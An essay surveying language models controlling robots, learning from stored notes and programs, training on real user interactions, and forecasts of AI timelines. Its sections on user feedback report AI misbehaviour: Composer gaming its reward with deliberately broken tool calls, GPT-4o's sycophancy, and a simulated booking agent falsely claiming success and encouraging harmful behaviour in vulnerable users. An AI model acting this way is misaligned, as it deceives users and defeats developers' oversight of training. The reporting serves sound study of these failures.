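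Ember-0, a benchmark from the robot infrastructure company XDOF, is a broader test, with 16 tasks for real two-armed robots and 30 trials of each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 19.6%, and that its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The new model tied a knot in a rope. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier trials.

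Language models now also hold the top two places in an index of robot-control systems, ahead of every model designed for robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground, which evaluates such systems, has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025. The share of their tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over one year, then to 43% in the next three months. Most real-robot tasks remain unsolved, though, and the robots are slow.

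### A simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine models on a harder machine, a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, each in a different scene, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. Artificial Analysis then tested it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, such as another melody to play on the toy piano.

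GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every episode of the piano task, the abacus task and a task of fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked to its goal in every navigation episode. Those four tasks presumably account for 40 of Astra's successes, which leaves 21 successes in 60 episodes on the other six tasks.

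The failures were also concentrated in particular tasks. Together, the nine models got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The 61% average is therefore little help in predicting how the robot would do on a new task, which it might nearly always complete or nearly always fail.

These results are from a simulator, but the same models also do well on real arms. On Artificial Analysis' test with physical robot arms, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, GPT-6.2 Sol 78 and Fable 5.2 75 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Artificial Analysis is already adding harder tasks.

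### Remembering the last attempt

To find out how much of Astra's skill depends on remembering what it has just done, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Physical Experience*, gave it 12 tasks on a real two-armed robot. They ran three trials per task, with at most 100 decisions in each. Their full system, LEXP, works as follows:

1. Astra receives the instruction, images from three cameras, the robot's state, the record of its recent actions and a short message of advice. It orders one movement and notes what the movement is for.
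2. Software checks that the movement is allowed, carries it out and records the result.
3. A planner, which keeps a list of subtasks, decides which one the robot has reached and proposes a method for it.
4. An experience module compares the plan with what happened. It writes or revises lessons, each with the conditions under which it applies, and uses the relevant ones to write the next message of advice.

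| What Astra had | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Current images and robot state only | 2 of 36 |
| The same, plus the record of its actions and their results | 19 of 36 |
| The full LEXP system | 23 of 36 |

Most of the gain came from the plain record. Astra picked up a key, a cable tie or a hex key in none of nine trials without the record and in eight with it. A model with no record of its last grasp has no information that it missed two centimetres to the left, so it's likely to repeat the mistake. Few people would run a robot without such a record, so the 2 in 36 baseline is artificially weak. The record helps only models that can use it. On the same three objects, Claude Opus 5.5 went from no successes to four with the record, while Sol 5.6, an older OpenAI model, went from one to none.

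The further rise from 19 to 23 could easily be chance. On three of the longer tasks, the full system succeeded in seven of nine trials and a version that couldn't store lessons succeeded in three, but nine trials are too few to be sure that this difference is real either.

In one example, a lesson did carry over between episodes. The robot had to move a slice of bread with tongs whose tips were out of the top camera's view. In the first episode, Astra took 333 seconds to turn the tongs so that the tips were visible. In the next two, it got a better view after 88 and 83 seconds by using the camera on its free wrist. A person could read that lesson, correct it or give it to another robot, all of which are hard to do with a change to a network's weights.

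### Notes from one practice scene

*EmbodiedEvo* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested lessons of this kind on a larger scale, in a simulated benchmark called RoboDojo. The paper first examined how Astra fails when it starts every episode from scratch. In tic-tac-toe, Astra understood the game but kept closing the gripper on air. It had used 367 of its 1,100 permitted actions by the time it first held a ring, and it ran out of time before finishing. In another task, it had to watch a demonstration and then repeat it, but it started moving before the demonstration ended.

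EmbodiedEvo lets an agent practise each task in one scene, which it can reset as often as its budget allows. The agent saves files of "skills", such as a grasping routine that checks whether the object was lifted, and "lessons", such as a reminder to make sure the demonstration has ended. Li and colleagues then freeze these files and give them to fresh agents, which must do the same task in new layouts without resets.

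With the same model and the same test scenes, the files raised the success rate from 8.50% to 30.17%. The gains were largest on tasks that require remembering what happened earlier. Inserting small parts and handling liquids remained difficult.

Astra's files also helped weaker models, raising Sol's success rate by 8.86 percentage points and Luna's by 5.50. This is an advantage over RL, since weights trained for one network generally don't work in a different one. But the agents had practised every task they were tested on, so the experiment tested how well they handle new layouts more than new tasks.

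### Programs that run without the model

A stored skill can also be a complete program. *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and elsewhere, uses two coding agents to write such programs. A researcher agent decides what to try and when to give up on an approach. An engineer agent writes the code, runs it on a real two-armed robot and looks for the cause of each failure. The agents start without camera calibration or ready-made controllers for the tasks. Once a program works, it runs without calling a language model, though it still uses live camera images and can recover from some mistakes.

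The agents can learn much more from a failure than a pass-or-fail reward provides. In one tic-tac-toe trial, the software rejected the placement of a ring because it measured an error of 80.6 millimetres. The engineer agent opened the photograph and saw five rings, but the software had counted four because two were touching. The agent changed the code to separate touching rings, and the measured error in the same photograph fell to 5.7 millimetres. The robot had placed the ring correctly, but an RL algorithm would have responded to the rejection by making that placement less likely in future.

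Wang and colleagues tested how much such evidence helps on four simulated tasks, with five rounds of revision each. Agents that received only the outcome and a few basic facts about each run wrote programs that succeeded 15.3% of the time. When agents also received video and the movements of the joints, their programs succeeded 54.2% of the time. The researchers ran only one development session for each combination of task and feedback type, so some of the difference may be luck.

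### What the 91% counts

PyRUA-REAL's average success rate over its eight real tasks is 91.1%. Wang and colleagues calculated this from attempts made during development, while the code was still changing, so it doesn't measure the reliability of the finished programs. The record presumably leaves out most of the early failures. Pushing a T-shaped block into position took 45 hours to work for the first time, so it is very unlikely to have succeeded in more than 90% of all attempts.

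The eighth task, plugging in an Ethernet cable, never worked without a language model. After ten days the agents had no program that could do it, and the scripted version failed in all four recorded attempts. After about 15 more hours of exploration, they had a version in which Astra makes decisions between the programmed movements, which succeeded in 10 of 17 attempts. The 91.1% average must include these assisted attempts, because if the cable task had scored zero, the other seven tasks would have needed to average 104%.

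The seven programs that run on their own include one that folds a towel, which Astra never managed in Zeng and colleagues' trials. Further revisions improved some of the programs after they first worked. For stacking five blocks and taking them down again, the success rate rose from 88.7% to 98.7%, and the average placement error fell from 2.69 to 0.44 millimetres, by the system's own visual estimate.

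Finished programs did well on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks:

| System | What it brings to the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Nothing from earlier attempts | 22.48% |
| EmbodiedEvo | Skills and lessons from one practice scene per task, plus written recipes | 37.82% |
| PyRUA-Lean, an earlier system | Writes its code during the task | 50.35% |
| PyRUA-REAL | A finished program for each task | 84.42% |

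The systems weren't tested under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues' programs could use depth measurements from the simulator in at least some of their tests, while EmbodiedEvo's agents had only colour images. The 84.42% is also somewhat uncertain, because the results for the five groups of tasks in the paper's main table average 85.5%, while the results quoted in its text are too low to average 84%.

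In a separate experiment on 32 of the tasks, the agents wrote programs for hidden layouts, with an average success rate of only 28%. They then received exact descriptions of where objects might be and continued working, and the average rose to 56%. Stacking bowls went from 0% to 86%, but putting away a laptop and headphones stayed at zero. Some of the improvement came from the extra practice, but programs are evidently much better when the agents know which variations to expect. A robot in an unfamiliar workshop (threshold B) wouldn't have such a description.

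What the agents learned on earlier tasks helped somewhat with new ones. The programs they wrote for eight new tasks succeeded 40.0% of the time with a library of basic skills and 21.3% of the time without it. Results improved on five of the eight tasks. In the real-world experiments, the agent sorting disks by size found that it could push a disk it couldn't grip into a better position, and the tic-tac-toe program later used the same trick.

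### Practice time compared with RL

The first success on each of the seven real tasks took 1.5 to 45 hours. HIL-SERL typically needed 1 to 2.5 hours of RL on a real arm to learn a task almost perfectly, so text and code haven't made physical practice shorter. They may save expert labour, since HIL-SERL needs a person who can take over the arm at any moment. PyRUA-REAL's agents worked mostly by themselves, although people helped in at least two cases. In one, a person suggested an image-recognition model that the agent had overlooked. In another, human input stopped the agent from repeatedly steering around an obstacle that wasn't there.

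Plugging in an Ethernet cable is the clearest case in which training the weights worked better. The model behind RLT could already do this reliably after training on demonstrations, and at most a few hours of RL then made it faster. PyRUA-REAL's agents spent ten days on a similar job without producing a program that worked. The set-ups differed, and this is one task from one team. But the result fits the failures with small parts in EmbodiedEvo, and Sutton's point that nobody can tell a child how to move its tongue.

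The lack of touch can't be the whole explanation. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of test tasks says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but learned that Physical Intelligence's robots do both by vision alone after hundreds of demonstrations. The images evidently contain enough information for these tasks. A network can learn from examples how a key looks when it's about to jam, while a programmer, whether a person or a language model, has to find a rule for recognizing it.

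### A model built for robots

Google DeepMind trained physical skill into the weights of Gemini Robotics 2.5. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. In a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to the Chinese press article *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Another model kept track of the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

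The company didn't disclose how many trials there were, how long they lasted or how fast the line ran. If each attempt is one bracket, 96% means one mistake in every 25 brackets, so someone still has to check the containers. That falls short of threshold A in most factories.

Vision-language-action models usually learn from robot demonstrations, so this one is a fair example of training a model instead of relying on notes and code. A model could reach 96% on a task like the Mercedes-Benz one by imitation alone, so that result isn't evidence for real-world RL in particular. The Robot Report says that a small version of this model's predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, could adapt to an entirely new robot body with a few hours of data. If retraining takes that little data, there is less reason to avoid it.

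Fine handling remains difficult even after training on robots. With five-fingered hands, Gemini Robotics 2 screwed in a light bulb 36% of the time and closed a ziplock bag 40%, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. With simple grippers, it succeeded in 89.6% of precise insertions.

The contrast between the two kinds of model may also be smaller than it looks, depending on what OpenAI trained Astra on. If the data included videos of people's hands or recordings of remotely controlled robots, Astra had already learned about physical work by imitation, and its success would support Vedder's forecast that robots will learn first from large collections of recordings. If the data included neither, general knowledge and spatial reasoning go much further than most roboticists expected. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations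 because they all start from the finished model, but they do show that Astra needed no further training for these robots.

### Speed and the cost of each decision

A language model that controls a robot directly spends most of its time thinking. In timings by Wang and colleagues, their finished program stacked five blocks, unstacked them and reset the scene in 3.0 minutes. PyRUA-Lean, which writes code as it goes, took 13.7 minutes for the same job, including 10.6 minutes of thinking. When Astra chose each movement itself, it took about ten times as long as the finished programs on stacking and tic-tac-toe. The program sorted eight disks onto a peg in 17 minutes, while neither of the other methods finished within two hours.

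These figures exclude the time spent developing the programs. The stacking program saves 10.7 minutes per run compared with PyRUA-Lean. If it took 45 hours to develop, as long as the slowest task took to work once, it would need about 250 runs to recover that time. A factory would complete that many runs within days, but a household that wants a shelf put up once never would, so direct control is better suited to odd jobs and programs to repeated ones.

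The delay matters more when something goes wrong quickly. A glass that slips from a gripper one metre above the floor lands in less than half a second. Trained policies choose 10 to 50 movements a second and could react in that time, while a language model would still be processing the image. A program can also react that fast, but only to events that its author thought of. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on the MIT website, lists delay and lower reliability as current limitations and predicts that both can be overcome.

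Each decision also costs money, and the cost grows over an episode because the model has to read the record of its earlier actions again every time. If each decision adds k tokens to the record, then over n decisions the model rereads

k × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. With 2,000 tokens per decision and 100 decisions, that is 9.9 million. OpenAI charges less for text that its model has already processed. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $1.00 per million such tokens, the rereading costs $9.90. GPT-6.2 Astra's price is $0.40, which brings it down to about $4. New images and the model's own reasoning cost extra. Short notes help here, since they can replace much of the record. EmbodiedEvo's skills and lessons worked about as well as the raw history of the practice scene, and made the test episodes 53% cheaper to run.

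Toropov's episodes with Astra cost about $5 each, which is cheap for an experiment. But at that price, a warehouse robot doing a thousand runs a day would cost $5,000 a day, far more than the worker it replaced (threshold C). Neither a finished program nor a small trained network running on the robot incurs model fees. Coding agents can also train such a network, as they did in the ENPIRE experiments. For a task like the Ethernet cable, this may be the most practical use of a language model, but the network would need demonstrations or real-world RL.

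## Training on interaction with people

Companies have trained RL agents on real people for years, though only for narrow tasks. They do this because episodes from a popular app are almost free. Customers use the app anyway, and their clicks show what they wanted. Training a robot in the real world requires buying the robot, resetting the scene and paying someone to judge each attempt.

### Recommender systems

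By 2018 YouTube was using RL to decide which videos to recommend. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a policy that picks from millions of items and learns from logs of how users reacted. Other versions of the recommender had chosen many of the videos in those logs, so the training has to correct for what the new version would have done differently. It multiplies the influence of each logged choice by

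w = π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

Here x is the information the system had about the user, and a is the video it recommended. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to recommend that video, the recommendation gets twice the weight.

The correction is much harder for a whole session because it multiplies the ratios for all the recommendations in that session. If the new policy is 20% more likely than the old one to make each of 20 choices, the session gets about 38 times the weight, so a few unusual sessions can dominate the training. The recommender in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) still needs such corrections because it learns only from recorded sessions.

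### Coding tools that learn from programmers

Cursor mostly avoids this problem by releasing a new model every few hours and training on fresh reactions to it. The action of its Tab feature is to show a programmer a suggested change or to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

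0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore scores best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The engineers could make it more cautious by raising the penalty.

Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests between one update and the next. In September 2025 Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they had previously accepted 30% of suggestions, they now rejected about 30% fewer. Most of the gain seems to have come from withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected, rather than from better code.

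In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and checks the result on its test suites. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

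These gains are small for so much data, but Composer had already trained at length in simulated coding environments. Small gains could also add up over many cycles, though it isn't clear that they have. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it credited the improvement to more training, more complex RL environments and new learning methods, but Cursor didn't say in its summary how much came from training on interactions with users.

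Composer also found ways to game its reward. The engineers had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so it learned to make a broken call whenever it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. They argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than with a benchmark, since users are trying to get something done. That's true when code is missing, but less so when users don't notice a flaw or even enjoy it.

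GitHub uses live reactions more cautiously for a similar product. It trains dozens of candidate models a month and measures how often programmers accept suggestions from the most promising ones. The acceptance rates help engineers choose a model, but don't directly change its weights.

### Learning from ordinary conversations

People rarely rate a chatbot's answers, but they often complain. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify users' messages in over a million logged ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of the messages, the user retried a request with some feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise.

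The researchers had a smaller model rewrite the unsatisfactory answers using the feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. When ten people compared the results, the trained model beat the original about 73% of the time. Filtering the data raised the gain on an automated test of user preferences from 2.5 points to 23.4, because many complaints were unreasonable, harmful or inconsistent with what the user had asked for earlier.

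One weakness is that the model learned to correct its own answers from complaints that users had made about ChatGPT's answers. The researchers had replaced ChatGPT's answers in the logs with answers from the model they were training.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, get a separate score for every token from the user's next message. The score is

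A = log [ π(token | conversation, next message) / π(token | conversation) ]

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. With the objection in its input, the model would be much less likely to write them. If the probability of "water" drops from 0.4 to 0.02, its score is the log of the ratio between them, log 0.05, or about −3, while the score of "YES" stays near zero. Unlike a thumbs-down, a complaint can thus show which part of an answer was wrong.

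Training on 14,000 logged conversations raised one model's win rate on a standard test of chat quality from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller model improved from 37.9% to 46.1% but got slightly worse at difficult maths and coding questions. In another of the study's experiments, a model adapted to one user's tastes over time, though the users were simulated.

Neither group released its improved model to the users and then trained on their new reactions. Jin and colleagues expect such a live loop to bring major gains. Cursor's results give this some support, but coding has clearer signs of success than most conversations.

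### How people differ from plugs

An engineer can pull out a plug and try again, but can't make a customer forget an insult. An app with millions of users can try its next idea on someone else, whereas an agent that negotiates with a company's five suppliers will soon have annoyed all of them.

People also adapt to the agent, whereas an object such as a socket responds to the hundredth push much as it did to the first. A supplier who notices that the agent always gives in on the third request will ask three times. Jin and colleagues expect users to give more feedback once they know that a model learns from it.

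People's habits with language models can change faster than their preferences about how the models should behave. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models two years earlier. The share who used them daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. A model trained on old conversations might therefore still have the right general aims but misjudge what people now ask for and how much they already know.

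Experiments on people also need consent. Kirk and colleagues obtained it and paid their participants. Trial and error does little harm with code suggestions, but it would be an unacceptable way to learn which replies make a suicidal person feel worse.

### One renewal for two thousand messages

Many social outcomes also arrive late and have many causes. Suppose an agent looks after a software company's customers, sends each one 2,000 messages over twelve months, and gets a reward of 1 if the customer then renews and 0 otherwise. A simple RL method would reward even a rude message if the customer renewed anyway. Other customers may leave because of budget cuts that had nothing to do with the agent.

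Averaging over many customers removes some of this noise. Suppose that admitting delays honestly raises the renewal rate from 80% to 82%. To have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company needs roughly

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

customers in each of two groups, where p is the average renewal rate and d is the difference between the groups. With p at 0.81 and d at 0.02, that comes to about 6,200 customers per group and a year's wait, all to evaluate one habit.

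The company could instead ask customers to rate the agent each day. But suppose a customer asks when a missing feature will arrive. A false "next week" might get a good rating 90% of the time, compared with 60% for an honest "not before spring", so training on the ratings would teach the agent to lie. Yet customers might renew 85% of the time after the honest answer and only 70% of the time after the false one.

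Spotify has a milder version of this problem, because it wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be listening to over 60 days. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict the 60-day result from the listening data so far and update the prediction as more arrives. The method was tested in simulations based on real listening records for 200 podcasts. An algorithm that looked only at whether people came back the next day kept making poor choices, and one that waited for the full result did about as badly for the first 60 days. The new method did almost as well as a hypothetical system that got the full result immediately. Spotify adopted the predictions after an A/B test in a system with hundreds of millions of users. Unlike the simulated version, the one in the A/B test didn't deliberately try out podcasts whose results were uncertain.

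The software company could likewise predict renewals from logins, complaints and the number of employees who use the product. It would need good historical data, since the podcast method lost most of its advantage in simulation when it started without knowledge of how earlier podcasts had fared. RL would also push the customer agent towards anything that raised the predicted renewal rate, such as sending needless alerts so that people log in. Spotify largely avoids this problem because a finished podcast episode doesn't change to improve its early numbers.

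### What happens when approval becomes the reward

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

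Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its automated tests looked good and users in an A/B test liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem because it measured whether users liked the model, which the training had just rewarded. A developer who trains on approval has to test for something else, such as whether the model tells people when they are wrong. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. The company had changed several things at once, so it's unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

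Kirk and colleagues provide cleaner evidence from real people. They trained a small language model on their participants' earlier ratings, then had those participants compare it with the original without knowing which was which. When choosing among four opening answers, people picked the original 22.0% of the time, the model trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, and a version that also adapted to each person 31.8%.

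An automated judge scored the two trained models half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. The models also acted more like friends than tools. People rated sycophantic answers higher even after the researchers controlled for answer length, which explains why training on ratings would increase sycophancy. The increase was modest, but the ratings came from paid volunteers in a study, and the researchers didn't update the models repeatedly, as a company might.

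*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used only simulated users and found far worse behaviour. In one task, the agent tried to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the agent mentioned it. After a few rounds of training, the agent was claiming that the booking had succeeded.

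In another task, users asked a chatbot for support with problems such as addiction. Only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would barely show this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it.

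The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect in the support task, even when they made up 75% of it. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations stopped the booking agent from lying, but the agent then learned to persuade users not to take the trip.

The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. They argue that the number matters little because a tiny minority is enough. That is reasonable for a product with hundreds of millions of users, provided the model can tell which of them reward bad advice.

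In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated users with hidden goals, some of whom wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 real Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were at fault in a dispute. Before this training, the model sided with 34% of the posters whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. This figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of simulated users who wanted this reassurance.

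The increase was nearly as large for posters who explicitly asked for honesty. The trained model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't, but it sided with both groups more often. When the researchers revealed users' goals during training, the model mostly flattered only those who wanted it, much as in the earlier experiment. A chatbot's honesty with one person may therefore depend on what other people wanted when it was trained. Five of six publicly released models that other developers had trained to be empathetic also sided with at-fault posters who asked for honesty more often than their original versions did, although those models differed from their originals in several ways.

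### Simulated people

Simulated users solve most of the practical problems of training on people, because developers can reset them and give them bad advice without hurting anyone. But simulated users differ from real people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on customer-service tasks such as changing a flight. They scored each simulated user from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour and judgements matched those of the people. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people, so a developer who tested only on simulated users would overestimate how well an agent performs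 with people.

This comparison probably understates the gap, because the people were paid volunteers following instructions to play customers, and a real customer who has lost a holiday is likely to be angrier than they were.

A simulator can be unrealistic and still be useful for training, as the robot experiments showed. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how useful simulated users are by training copies of a small assistant with different ones and having 283 people compare the results. An assistant trained with a language model that was only told to act like a user did no better than the untrained assistant, winning 51% of comparisons. When the researchers first trained the simulated user on real people's messages to chatbots, the resulting assistant won 58%.

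A larger simulator trained on human messages produced a clearly better assistant on an automated benchmark, but a larger role-playing model did not. The larger simulator helped most with creative writing, role-playing and editing, where success depends on what the user wants. There was no significant difference in maths or coding.

The two studies partly conflict. UserLM-8B, one of the simulators Zhou and colleagues tested, was also trained on real users' messages but scored only 62.0, below many general-purpose models. The tasks differed, and customer service requires a simulator to follow detailed instructions. Still, a simulator's overall resemblance to people may not predict well how useful it is for training.

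Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each of their participants, using the participant's own description of their values and preferences. The simulated participants' overall ranking of the four models matched that of the real ones. But they picked the same favourite as their human counterpart only 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. This rose to 40% when they were given the person's actual conversations to judge. The real participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulation may therefore be good enough to predict which assistant most people will like, but it's a poor way to learn what a particular customer wants.

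All three comparisons with real people involved short conversations. None tested whether a simulated customer loses trust over several months, or whether a simulated employee works harder after a frank talk with a manager. Developers could simulate these changes, but they would have little evidence that the simulation was accurate.

### Whether human records are enough

An optimist about token-based systems could argue that most social skill is already on record. People have written down an enormous number of arguments, apologies, sales calls and lessons, often including how the other person reacted. A model trained on these records has examples of far more negotiations than any negotiator could take part in. Suh and colleagues offer some support for this argument. They trained a simulator on records of human messages and used it to improve an assistant for real people, without any live practice.

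But those records came from people talking to AI assistants, and a company can only collect them by releasing an assistant and letting people react to it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about what a model could learn from letters, novels and transcripts of people talking to each other.

Records of other people's actions can also mislead. Suppose they show that buyers who threatened to leave usually got a discount. Many of those buyers probably had a better offer from someone else, and the seller knew it. An agent that copies the threat without having another offer may lose the deal. Similarly, if managers mostly give harsh criticism to employees who are already struggling, the records will make criticism look more harmful than it is. To separate the effect of an action from the reasons people had for taking it, someone has to try the action in cases where they wouldn't normally take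 it.

Teaching depends even more obviously on responses to one's own actions. An explanation that helps one pupil can confuse another, and a textbook contains no record of which pupils it confused. But a language model doesn't necessarily need training on pupils to respond to them. It can read a wrong answer, work out the misunderstanding and try another explanation without changing its weights. Live training would matter most for habits whose harm appears later, such as giving hints so detailed that pupils finish every exercise but remember nothing.

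A direct test would give one group of pupils a tutor trained only on records and another group a copy that had also trained on the results of its own lessons. The researchers would need the families' consent and would have to wait until the end of the school year to measure what the pupils remembered.

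## How long it may take: the forecasts and their assumptions

Some forecasters expect AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, which leaves time to run a trial that lasts a school year about three times. Such forecasts mostly concern work done at a computer, and they leave out physical work or assume that robots will follow. Forecasts about robots are rarer, and several predict when a product will go on sale, which may be long before it works well.

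### Dates for computer work

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

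Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself and project several trends from there. The simpler projections give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match that 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027. But in August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of that model. They haven't determined why the model was wrong, so its February date deserves less weight than the simpler projections.

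These forecasts leave out real-world RL because an AI researcher works in software and white-collar work needs no robot. But white-collar work includes managing staff and keeping customers, where the results of a decision can take a year to appear. If AI has to practise those jobs on real people, the white-collar milestone could come well after the AI researcher milestone.

Dwarkesh Patel doubted in December 2025 that automated researchers would solve learning from experience, but he has since changed his mind. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

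Progress by language models in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2024 they could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research suits such models even better, because mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a training method works, which it can measure.

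The researcher Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is defining measures that a model can't game. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggested several, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. That is a sensible test of learning ability, which a robot in an unfamiliar workshop would also need, but a model could pass it and still jam the plug. Patel's argument from mathematics also leaves out real-world RL, so the date for "every field" is much better supported for programming than for electrical work.

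Other forecasters give far later dates for a similar milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, collected in April and May, of when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI would have to do this on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records.

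Those dates apply only if the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. An expert with those views would put the chance of reaching it by 2050 at about 40%. That chance would reach 50% around 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and the experts' 75% date of 2065.

The survey does not cover real-world RL in robots because it excludes physical work by definition. It also predates METR's findings at Anthropic, and its short-term forecasts already look slow. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 a model could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

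Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for "full automation". In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. If full automation includes physical work, Erdil's 2040 date is for a more demanding milestone than threshold C, which is a broad range of work at a competitive cost. The forecast does not specify whether robots will reach that milestone through real-world RL.

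### Dates for robots

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 112 people have estimated the chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030. The site's forecast rose from 42% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. This is the closest published forecast to threshold B, learning new tasks in unfamiliar places with little human help. But its condition is easier to meet than threshold B, because a cheap robot might learn from video and still do the task badly. Learning from video is a kind of imitation, so a robot could also meet the condition without any real-world RL.

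Traders on a prediction market were less confident about a robot that does household chores reliably. The market, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?*, stood at 67% in January 2025 and 49% in December. A robot trained by any method would count. The December price predates the sharp gains language models made in robot control in 2026, so it may be out of date.

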